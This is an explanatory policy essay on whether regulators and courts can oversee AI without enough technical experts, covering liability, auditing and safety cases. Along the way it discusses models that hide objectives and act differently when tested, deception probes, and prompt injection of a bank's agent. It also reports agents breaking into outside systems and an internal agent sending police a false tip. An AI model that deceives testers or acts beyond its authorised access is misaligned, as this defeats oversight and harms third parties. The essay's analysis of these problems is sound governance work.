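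CAISSI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been filling in since, while keeping that job. Like the British institute, CAISSI isn't a regulator, and AI companies' cooperation with it began as a voluntary arrangement. In September, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes the cars itself and publishes the data.

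CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had more recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes.

Others think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit, because an agency with no permanent director and a tiny budget may get little attention from companies or other parts of government, and a supporter in the White House could change that. The staff's independence would matter less if they couldn't afford to test anything.

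The centre stopped publishing before the reported change, so the White House arrangement may not have caused the halt. But the two together make the centre's work hard to judge from outside. A state attorney general suing a developer, or a bank choosing a model, can't use an unpublished government test. Extra money would help the White House understand the models better, but everyone else would benefit only if CAISSI started publishing again.

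The centre has had respected experts before. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, hired Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to lead its safety work soon after the government set it up. A regulator can lose expertise faster than it gained it, especially when it relies on a few people who could easily get better-paid jobs.

### What no number of staff can test

Some checks are difficult because there aren't enough people to do them, and others because no reliable method exists yet. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators increasingly need assurances that no method can yet reliably provide. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues while appearing to pursue the one its developer intended.

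Most tests of AI models are behavioural, meaning that testers give the model tasks and record what it does. But a model with a hidden objective might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Its record would then be identical to that of a model without the objective, so the testers couldn't distinguish between the two.

The logic is hard to fault if the model hides its objective perfectly. It is weaker if the model sometimes slips. Suppose the testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that any model without one will pass their test. Let *q* be the chance that a model with a hidden objective also passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model that passed has a hidden objective is

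0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9)

If *q* is 1, the answer is still 10%, so the test was useless. If *q* is 0.2, meaning the test catches four out of five such models, the answer falls to about 2%, which is useful evidence but not proof.

But nobody knows *q*. To measure it, testers would need a set of models that they know have hidden objectives and that hide them as well as the real ones would. Repeating the test wouldn't solve this, because a model that can recognise a test once can probably recognise it a hundred times. So Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests can't *verify* the absence of a hidden objective, but a regulator shouldn't conclude that such tests are worthless.

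They consider behavioural tests good enough to measure bias or resistance to specified attacks, and to show that a model *has* a capability. For example, if a model breaks into a test server, evaluators don't need to examine its internals to know that it can.

Prompt injection mostly belongs to this testable group, which helps the bank. The shortage of skilled people therefore matters more here than the limits of the science. A regulator with capable staff could measure how often a given set of attacks succeeds, and a single success would disprove a claim of immunity. The regulator couldn't prove that no successful attack exists, but better testers would give it a more realistic success rate. In the experiments described earlier, testers who revised their attacks found many weaknesses that the unchanged attacks had missed.

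Seth and Sankarapu also overstate how much the law demands. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and gave California's SB 53 their worst rating because they think its claims about catastrophic risk need evidence from inside the model that no independent tester can get. But SB 53 mainly requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can comply without proving anything about its model's objectives, as they concede when they distinguish what satisfies a law from what an outsider can verify. Their argument is therefore a good reason for regulators to take little reassurance from a company's compliance, but it doesn't show that the company's duties are impossible to enforce.

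### Looking inside the model

The alternative is to examine the model's internal computations. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes while answering to predict whether the answer is honest. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

Those rates are impressive, but a regulator would still have many false alarms to deal with. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the probe would catch at least 950 of the 1,000 deceptive answers in a million. It would also flag 9,990 honest answers, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. Researchers train the probe on examples of deception they already have, so it might miss a kind they haven't thought of.

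Seth and Sankarapu also cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams that had both the training data and tools for examining the model's internals did much better than one that had no access to the data. This is encouraging, but the data may have helped as much as the tools did. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the study of models' internals isn't yet mature enough to solve the problem alone.

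Their assessment of what outsiders can examine is based on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025. Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the legal power to demand much closer access to a model, and it could test the extent of that power by asking to run probes. It would need staff who can build a probe and judge how far to trust its results, so a lack of expertise can make the limits of the science worse.

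### More inspections in Gujarat

An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that a regulator with twice the staff would not get twice the results. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to roughly double the number of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. Normally the regulator itself decided which plants to visit.

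The plants that got extra, randomly assigned inspections complied only slightly better with pollution limits. The economists think this is because the regulator already had a fair idea of which plants polluted most and used its own inspections to find them. The random inspections mostly found smaller violations, which rarely led to punishment because the regulator reserved severe penalties for extreme cases. Using a statistical model, the economists estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator would reduce pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

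This applies only partly to AI. Gujarat's inspectors could sample the air from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, while the AI Office has no agreed limit for how often a model may follow a stranger's instructions. The inspectors also had thousands of factories to choose from. Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, make the most capable models, so the AI Office hardly needs secret tips to decide which ones to inspect.

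A regulator still has to target its inspections within each company. OpenAI's monitoring covered most of its internal coding agents but not the hacking tests that went wrong. An inspector who picked a system at random would probably have found a monitored one and been satisfied. An inspector who knew that companies switch off their safeguards for hacking tests would have asked about those tests first.

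Outside reports can help the AI Office decide what to investigate. According to Politis, it has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, reports from whistleblowers and concerns from companies that build on other companies' models. The bank's integrator could use the third channel to report that an update had made its agent easier to mislead. Such reports are the Office's closest equivalent to the Gujarat inspectors' knowledge of their local factories, but it still needs people who can tell a serious report from a confused one.

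Whether a company signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice looks like a less reliable signal, because it seems to do little to predict where the next failure will happen. Christoph reports that the Commission plans to put more trust in companies that signed and to send more information requests to those that didn't, which saves staff time. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code, and models from all three broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Meta, which didn't sign, had similar incidents.

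### Has the shortage weakened enforcement?

The most direct evidence comes from people who deal with the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* article, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act. Voss also criticised the enforcement in the autumn, but blamed the Commission's working methods, which he considers too slow for AI. If he is right, adding staff without changing those methods might not help much.

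There are other explanations for what the Office has and hasn't done. Even with 500 experts in July, it could still have faced doubts about whether the AI Act covers the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so nobody can enforce those yet. Politics may also matter. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

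Four months is also very little time. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. That team was larger and included people with years of experience in competition cases. It opened formal proceedings against X within months, but its first cases produced no fines in their first year. The lack of a fine under the AI Act by December 2026 therefore isn't evidence that the AI Office is too small. A better sign would be whether it starts evaluating models itself, because that power depends most on its technical staff.

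Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI told Soares that the Office should focus its limited resources on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems sensible, because one weakness in a popular model can affect thousands of agents. But the Office would then do little about a bank that lets its agent open every customer's record.

That job belongs mainly to national authorities, and much less is known about their expertise. The Commission has said that effective enforcement depends on member states giving them adequate resources. PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act* quotes Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, as saying that "most member states are almost broke". Zenner runs Voss's office, so his view isn't independent of Voss's, and his remark doesn't show how many specialists any particular authority has.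 A financial supervisor, for example, may have hundreds of people who understand banks but nobody with experience of attacking language models.

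## Can lawsuits do the work of a regulator that lacks expertise?

Lawsuits can do some of a regulator's job. They work for failures like the bank's leak, where somebody notices the harm, traces it to a company and can expect that company to pay. Disasters are a poor fit because no company could pay for the damage.

### Four factors and which way they point

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares letting victims sue after an accident with setting safety rules beforehand as ways to control a danger. The choice depends on who knows more about the danger, whether the company that causes harm can pay for it, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

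Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) describes a regulator that can't tell dangerous companies from safe ones, so it sets one standard for all of them. Safe companies then spend too much on precautions, and dangerous ones too little. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes can instead choose its precautions using what it knows about itself.

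Lawsuits mostly suit AI security better than regulation does, because companies know more about the risks. A developer knows its model's weaknesses and a bank knows its own records, while the Institute for Law & AI sees a major gap between what AI companies and governments understand about the technology. The exception is when a company doesn't realise it is taking a risk. A bank that has never heard of prompt injection won't guard against it, however high the damages would be. Britain's cybersecurity agency knows about prompt injection, so a rule limiting AI agents' permissions could protect that bank's customers even if the officials enforcing it couldn't test a model.

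Regulation can work better than lawsuits when the liable party can't pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls people and companies "judgment proof" if they can't pay in full what a court orders. In the earlier example, limiting the agent's permissions cost €15,000 a year and, once the developer had done its part, cut the yearly chance of a €2 million leak from 3% to 1%. Suppose a small integrator with €600,000 in assets is responsible for limiting the permissions and is liable for every leak. It can't lose more than it has, so the precaution saves it an average of only €12,000 a year, which is less than the precaution costs, and it won't take it.

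A leading developer could easily pay €2 million, but could not cover the damage from a disaster. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing for the backlash to a catastrophic incident. The executives think the most likely incident is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water.

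The case for regulation is also stronger when those who cause harm might escape a lawsuit. In October, Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Kahn, the police system flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic told the governments involved only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents in its logs. If there had been a victim, they probably wouldn't have known whom to sue. Victims may also decide not to sue if each has lost only about €100, as in a leak of customer records.

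Courts can raise damages to partly correct for harmful incidents that never result in liability. If only one harmful incident in four leads to a successful claim, a court could award four times the harm, following a formula in Shavell (2008), *Liability for accidents*. But the court would then have to estimate how many incidents nobody discovered.

Cost favours lawsuits for some firms and regulation for others. Regulation costs money every year, while a lawsuit costs nothing until somebody is harmed. This favours lawsuits for the thousands of banks and other firms that deploy agents, most of which may never have a serious leak. But lawsuits are expensive when they happen. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. Regulation may be cheaper for the few leading developers, because each supplies thousands of customers, and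 testing a model once may cost less than arguing about it in hundreds of courts.

Shavell thinks societies already use lawsuits and regulation roughly as the four factors suggest. If someone cuts down a tree and it lands on a neighbour's garage, the neighbour can sue. For nuclear accidents and asbestos, governments set rules in advance as well as allowing lawsuits. The bank's leak is more like the fallen tree, while an AI-assisted attack on a power grid is more like a nuclear accident.

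### The federal government's preference for existing law

The Trump administration relies on liability for more than this. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make those who create the technology liable for it. According to Uren, he complained that AI companies were asking for liability shields, or for waivers from competition law so they could coordinate on safety. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would work better than new rules.

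Lawsuits appeal to a government with few experts because victims find the harm, their lawyers hire the specialists, and no official has to decide in advance how secure a model should be.

On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, a new federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force warned developers that they must report incidents immediately and remedy all the harm. It said that delays and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", but did not say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. Kahn considers this the closest the administration has come to ordering AI companies to do anything. The warning is more like regulation than liability, because it applies even if no victim sues, and someone in government will have to judge whether a company's fix was adequate.

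Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want new laws imposing civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models when those systems are misused. The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal described earlier, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Criminal penalties could deter executives even when their company is too poor to pay damages, because they could still go to prison. But serious crimes usually require intent or at least recklessness, which is hard to prove when nobody told an agent to break in.

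Existing law has the same difficulty. Experts say it may not cover rogue agents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The main federal hacking statute, for example, mostly covers people who *intentionally* enter a computer without permission.

Courts have also set few precedents on who pays for an agent's actions or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. The senators' proposal would cover both makers and users, but that doesn't determine how much each should pay.

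A more basic limitation is that courts act only after the damage. A company that expects to pay will still take precautions beforehand, but to expect that, it has to be able to predict how a court will rule, which is difficult without precedents. The first few cases could take years, during which the models will change many times. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, filed four months after the attack, has not yet produced a ruling.

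### Can courts judge the technology?

Most judges know less about language models than the AI Office's technical staff do. Courts rely on experts whom each side hires for the case, rather than on experts of their own. They can also order a company to hand over logs, test results and internal messages.

An Oklahoma case against Toyota shows how much a lawsuit can achieve. In 2011, NASA engineers working for the US car safety regulator reported that they had found no electronic cause for sudden acceleration in Toyotas. Lawyers for a driver and the family of a passenger who died in a crash hired Michael Barr, a software engineer, and Toyota had to let his team examine its source code. In 2013, Barr told the jury that faults in the code could make a car accelerate out of control. The jury awarded $3 million, six years after the crash, and Toyota disputed the verdict.

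Courts can sometimes get good experts more easily than regulators can, because the parties to a lawsuit can pay more. The EU's AI Office can't match AI companies' salaries, but a law firm with a large enough claim can pay a specialist well for a few months. That won't help a customer with a €100 claim unless thousands of customers sue together. Independent experts may also be hard to find, because many of the people who know the leading models best work for the companies that make them, or hope to.

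Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), US federal judges have had to check that an expert's method is reliable before allowing the testimony, for example by asking whether anyone has tested the method and how often it gives wrong answers. A judge might miss that a developer's expert left out revised attacks, just as an official might. But the customers' expert has a strong incentive to point out the omission, while an official reading the developer's file may have nobody to do so.

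If the experts contradict each other, the judge or jury may believe the more confident one. English courts reduce this problem by making experts' duty to the court override their duty to whoever pays them. The courts can also order both sides to share an expert. American federal judges can appoint a neutral expert but seldom do. Jurors may also infer from the damage that the company was at fault. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. This would help victims, but careful companies could also be held liable.

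A regulator's permanent staff can also test a model before anyone is hurt, compare several developers, and use what they learn from one investigation in the next. Experts hired for a lawsuit leave when it ends, and if the parties settle, much of the evidence may stay confidential. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the trial, in which case the experts can't repeat the attack unless the court has made the developer keep a working copy.

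### What strict liability saves a judge from deciding

Shavell explains that a court applying negligence has to know both how much care a company should have taken and how much it took, while a court applying strict liability only has to observe the harm. If the developer is strictly liable for the leak, a judge doesn't have to decide whether it trained the model well enough to resist hidden instructions.

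The customers still have to prove their losses and show that the developer's model caused them. If a thief used an employee's stolen password, the agent may have played no part. Shavell argues that strict liability needs this limit, because a company that had to pay for harm it didn't cause might give up a useful product. Proving causation also takes technical evidence, but the logs may be enough. The EU's product liability rules leave the judge more to decide, because they also require proof of a defect.

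Even under strict liability, a court needs a standard of care when two parties should both take precautions. Shavell analyses accidents that an injurer and a victim could each help prevent and finds that the court must know the right level of care for at least one of them. The same applies to the developer and the bank, and it matters whose care the court has to judge.

The rule recommended earlier makes the bank pay unless the developer was careless, so the court has to judge how carefully the model was trained. The reverse rule makes the developer pay unless the bank was careless. With the earlier figures, both companies still take their precautions under the reverse rule. The bank spends €15,000 to avoid an expected bill of €60,000, and the developer spends €8,000 to reduce its own expected bill from €40,000 to €20,000. But the court only has to judge whether the bank gave its agent too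 much access, which a judge with little technical knowledge is more likely to get right.

Strict liability works only if the developer can charge for the risk or refuse risky customers, and it can do neither if it has published the weights for anyone to download. Kahn warns that such liability could hold back open-source AI and push AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. The second effect makes sense because a developer that has to pay for a bank's leaks may prefer to run the agent itself.

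Strict liability also works less well against companies with little money. Under strict liability, the integrator with €600,000 in assets would not spend €15,000 to limit the agent's permissions, because this would save it only €12,000 a year. Under negligence, it would spend the money, because doing so would eliminate an expected bill of €18,000. Courts may also get more cases under strict liability, though each should be cheaper to decide. Shavell doesn't think it is clear which rule costs less overall.

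### Weil's punitive damages for disasters that nobody could pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants liability to cover even catastrophic risks. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing the most advanced AI systems to blasting with dynamite, which is subject to strict liability because it is uncommon and dangerous even when people are careful. The comparison fits a test with hundreds of hacking agents better than it fits a bank's email agent, which is no longer uncommon.

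But strict liability alone does little about the largest risks. Weil writes in Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, its developer would go bankrupt, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the harm might be even greater. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters of this kind.

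Weil's solution is to make developers pay for the risk of a disaster when they cause a smaller accident that could have become one. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for AI companies to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

Courts could make a developer account for the risk of a disaster it could never pay for by adding punitive damages when a smaller, related accident happens. Suppose that releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 million. The release also creates a 1% chance of a related accident costing $5 million, which the developer could pay. To raise the developer's expected liability by $10 million, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened.

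The calculation of punitive damages depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the chance of disaster were one in 100,000, the punitive damages should be $10 billion. Strict liability relieves the court of deciding how much care was enough, but under Weil's proposal it must still estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Weil hopes that AI safety researchers can help with the calculation, so courts would depend on much the same scarce experts as regulators do.

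Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents without making a disaster less likely. In the example, cutting the chance of the smaller accident from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the developer's expected punitive damages from $10 million to $1 million, even if the risk of disaster stayed the same. Weil concedes this problem in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He wants the formula to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected, so that punitive damages are highest when preventing the accident also helps prevent the disaster, but a court would then have to estimate that connection as well.

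In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with disasters that might come without any smaller accident first. He also accepts that liability can't deal well with a developer that makes its competitors hurry and take less care, because courts couldn't reasonably hold that developer responsible for its competitors' accidents.

American law would have to change too. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* names two obstacles: victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, but in the example they are 200 times the compensation.

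The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, because nobody was hurt but hundreds of agents were out of their developer's control. To use his formula, a court would have to decide which larger disaster the break-in pointed to and how likely that disaster was. Two experts could in good faith give answers that differ by a factor of a thousand.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments pass proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because he thinks liability deals directly with the central problem of advanced AI. He makes a good case for stronger liability, but his proposal requires the most technical knowledge for the disasters where ordinary damages work worst.

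### Shavell's case for using both

Regulation and lawsuits can be used together. In an example from Shavell's model, the harm a company could cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and spending more on precautions makes an accident less likely. If there are no lawsuits and the regulator can't tell which companies could cause more harm, its best option is to make each company spend $86.12 on precautions. The table shows what changes when victims can also sue.

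| Each company's assets | Chance that victims sue | Better system if used alone | Spending the regulator should require if victims can also sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Lawsuits | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Lawsuits | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

With the assets and chances of a lawsuit in the first two rows, combining regulation and lawsuits is better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower minimum because the more dangerous companies will spend more than it requires to avoid paying damages. The minimum still helps because the less dangerous companies would otherwise do too little.

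A regulator with few experts could set modest requirements that an ordinary inspector can check, such as keeping logs and not letting an agent open every customer's record, and leave harder questions about the model to the courts. But meeting those requirements must not excuse a company from doing more. Shavell notes that obeying a regulation generally doesn't protect a company from being sued. If it did, companies would have no reason to do more than the minimum.

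In the last row, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any company spend more than the regulator requires, so lawsuits add nothing. AI disasters belong here because the harm would far exceed any developer's assets. Only regulation can then make companies take precautions. Shavell's model assumes that even a poorly informed regulator knows how dangerous the companies are on average, but no regulator yet knows this for the most capable AI models. To find out, a regulator would need its own technical staff or somebody else's.

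## Can auditors, insurers and reporting rules make up for missing expertise?

Auditors, insurers and reporting rules can reduce the number of experts a regulator needs, but not to zero. Private auditors can do most of the testing if the regulator can recheck some of it, and a large experiment in India suggests that such rechecks keep auditors honest. The evidence for the other substitutes is weaker. Understanding a company's own safety documents takes more expertise than one might expect, incident reports can leave out the worst incidents, and many insurers have refused to cover AI.

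### Private regulators that compete for clients

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the requirement would cover.) The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several regulators that it expects to achieve it. Each AI company picks one, pays it and follows its rules, and can switch if another is cheaper or easier to work with. The government then measures the results and can revoke the licence of a private regulator whose clients do badly.

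An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), distinguishes this from self-regulation because the government, not the company, chooses the outcome. The market is meant to attract money and talent. A private regulator isn't bound by the pay scales that hold back the EU's AI Office, and if it invents a better way to test models, it can sell it in every country that licenses the regulator.

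The scheme works best when officials can count the outcome, as they can with car crashes. A leak from the bank's email agent may go unnoticed, and some disasters have never happened. Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. In this example, a panel of experts would license testing companies by judging whether their work "warrants high confidence" that the model can resist the best known attacks. The panel would need the same kind of scarce experts as direct regulation, though probably fewer, because it would examine a few testing companies rather than every model.

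Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need technical expertise to evaluate private regulators' results, and that the threat of losing a licence has to be realistic. With so few leading developers, it may be hard to make that threat realistic, because if the government revoked a regulator's licence, its clients might have no other regulator to use. A private regulator with three equally large clients would also lose a third of its income if one of them left over a strict ruling.

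### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety and security standards and audit each member developer once a year. Developers would join voluntarily, and in return a certified developer couldn't be sued for injuries or losses that arise when somebody else misuses its model. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness, deceit, or harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it wouldn't have helped OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face.

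Developers might all choose the most lenient private body. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence. Every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls this a "blunt instrument". It might deter the commission from revoking licences as much as it deters developers from choosing lenient bodies, since one revocation would expose several companies to lawsuits at once.

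The commission would mainly have to judge whether an applicant has the technical skill to do the audits it proposes. That takes fewer people than auditing the developers, but its staff would have to be skilled enough to recognise a weak test. Many qualified auditors would come from AI companies and might still own shares in them. Ball suggests making them sell the shares, or limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

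California considered a similar bargain. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Fathom, where Ball is a fellow, backed SB 813, a bill that would have given certified companies some legal protection. An early version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators later dropped that presumption.

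California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law doesn't require companies to undergo audits, and a court may consider an audit but doesn't have to accept its conclusion (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an independent verification organisation. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot programme.

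SB 813 lets a company pay the verifier that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a company that dislikes the result can still hire a different verifier next time.

### A clearing house that assigns the auditors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearing house that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign auditors to those companies instead of letting them choose their own. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so private auditors under public oversight should do more of the work.

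Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, so it is an overstatement to say that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. But after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chose both the outside investigators and the period they examined, choices a neutral body could have made.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who hired the auditors

The four economists who studied pollution inspections in Gujarat also ran an experiment on private auditors there (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). It involved 473 industrial plants that had to submit a yearly pollution audit. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking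 all the measurements.

For two years, about half the plants, chosen at random, came under a different system. The researchers randomly assigned each one an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

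Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system cut that by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where someone other than the plant had hired them. This suggests that incentives, and not only better auditors, explain at least part of the change.

The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because these plants had started so far above it. A few control plants with extremely high readings also account for part of the average effect. When the economists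 capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus started, which suggests the bonus helped. Gujarat made random assignment a statewide rule in 2015.

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors already had to renew their certification every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. These safeguards are much like the ones California is now planning, but they weren't enough in Gujarat while plants chose their own auditors. The result favours the clearing house over Ball's plan and regulatory markets, both of which let the company choose. It doesn't favour making the clearing house voluntary, because Gujarat's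 plants couldn't legally opt out, and the state could close them or cut off their electricity.

### What rechecking an AI audit would take

An engineering college could repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. Repeating a test of an AI model is harder because the developer may have updated the model since the first test. The rechecker needs a saved copy with the same instructions, tools and filters, because testing the model alone wouldn't reproduce a test of the bank's whole agent.

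Chance also affects the result. Suppose an auditor tries to mislead the agent 1,000 times and succeeds five times, while the rechecker makes the same number of attempts and succeeds 12 times. The rechecker's success rate is more than twice the auditor's, but a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. A regulator that cut the auditor's pay on this evidence could easily be punishing it for a difference caused by chance.

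Even a large gap between the two testers' results doesn't prove dishonesty, because a more skilled attacker will succeed more often. The regulator could make both testers use the same list of attacks, but developers would soon train their models to resist that list. A secret list would help. The US standards agency NIST has launched a programme that evaluates models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. An expert would still have to keep adding new attacks to the list.

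Audits are much easier to recheck at companies that deploy agents. If one auditor reports that a bank's agent can open only the record of the customer who wrote in, a second auditor can try to make it open another customer's record and get something close to a yes-or-no answer. There are also thousands of deployers, as there were hundreds of plants in Gujarat, so an auditor who displeases one has plenty of other work. But there are only a handful of leading developers, so random assignment would send the same few auditors back to the same few companies.

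### Making the company write the proof

A regulator can also require the company to assess its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. The company knows its systems best, and the regulator only has to check that the plan is sound and that the company follows it. California's SB 53 works roughly this way.

Some evidence suggests that writing a plan changes behaviour. In 2007, the economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 American factories and found that those in 14 states with planning rules for toxic chemicals reduced their releases more than factories elsewhere. However, the factories reported their own releases, so the finding depends partly on their honesty.

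Another weakness of AI plans is that there is no agreed measure of success. Hadfield and Clark examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It requires a company to adopt a policy, set objectives, assess impacts and keep records, but leaves the technical details to the company. A bank with excellent documents could therefore meet such a standard even if its AI agent opens every customer's record.

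A *safety case* is more demanding, because it is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The bank might claim in its safety case that no email from a stranger can make the agent send records to an outside address. It would then explain that ordinary program code blocks all outside addresses, and attach the code and the test results. An official can challenge each step separately, which is harder to do with a general assurance that the agent is secure.

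But the official reviewing a safety case has to be able to find the missing step. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review later called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. The contractor, the defence ministry and an independent adviser all failed to catch the problem, and they knew far more about aircraft than most regulators know about language models.

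The simplest safety case for an AI model also no longer works for leading models. In 2024, researchers including staff of Britain's AI Security Institute published a template for arguing that a model was safe because it wasn't capable of serious hacking. A regulator could check this fairly easily by giving the model hacking tasks. Leading models can now hack, so their developers have to argue that their safeguards will work. That is harder to check, because perhaps only a clever attacker could show that the safeguards fail.

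If the burden of proof is reversed, a developer can't release a model until it has shown that the model is safe enough. The regulator no longer has to show that the model is dangerous, so the developer no longer benefits from silence or evasive answers, such as those California alleges OpenAI gave.

Making developers prove that their systems are secure helps much less when a bad application looks plausible. Suppose ten developers apply for approval, two of them have poor security, and the officials can't tell which. If the officials approve everyone, they let through two poorly secured models, and if they reject everyone, they block eight sound ones. Since 1962, American drug makers have had to prove that new drugs work, and the agency that reviews their evidence still employs thousands of people. The requirement gives those experts better evidence, but the agency still needs them to judge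 it.

### The incidents that nobody reports

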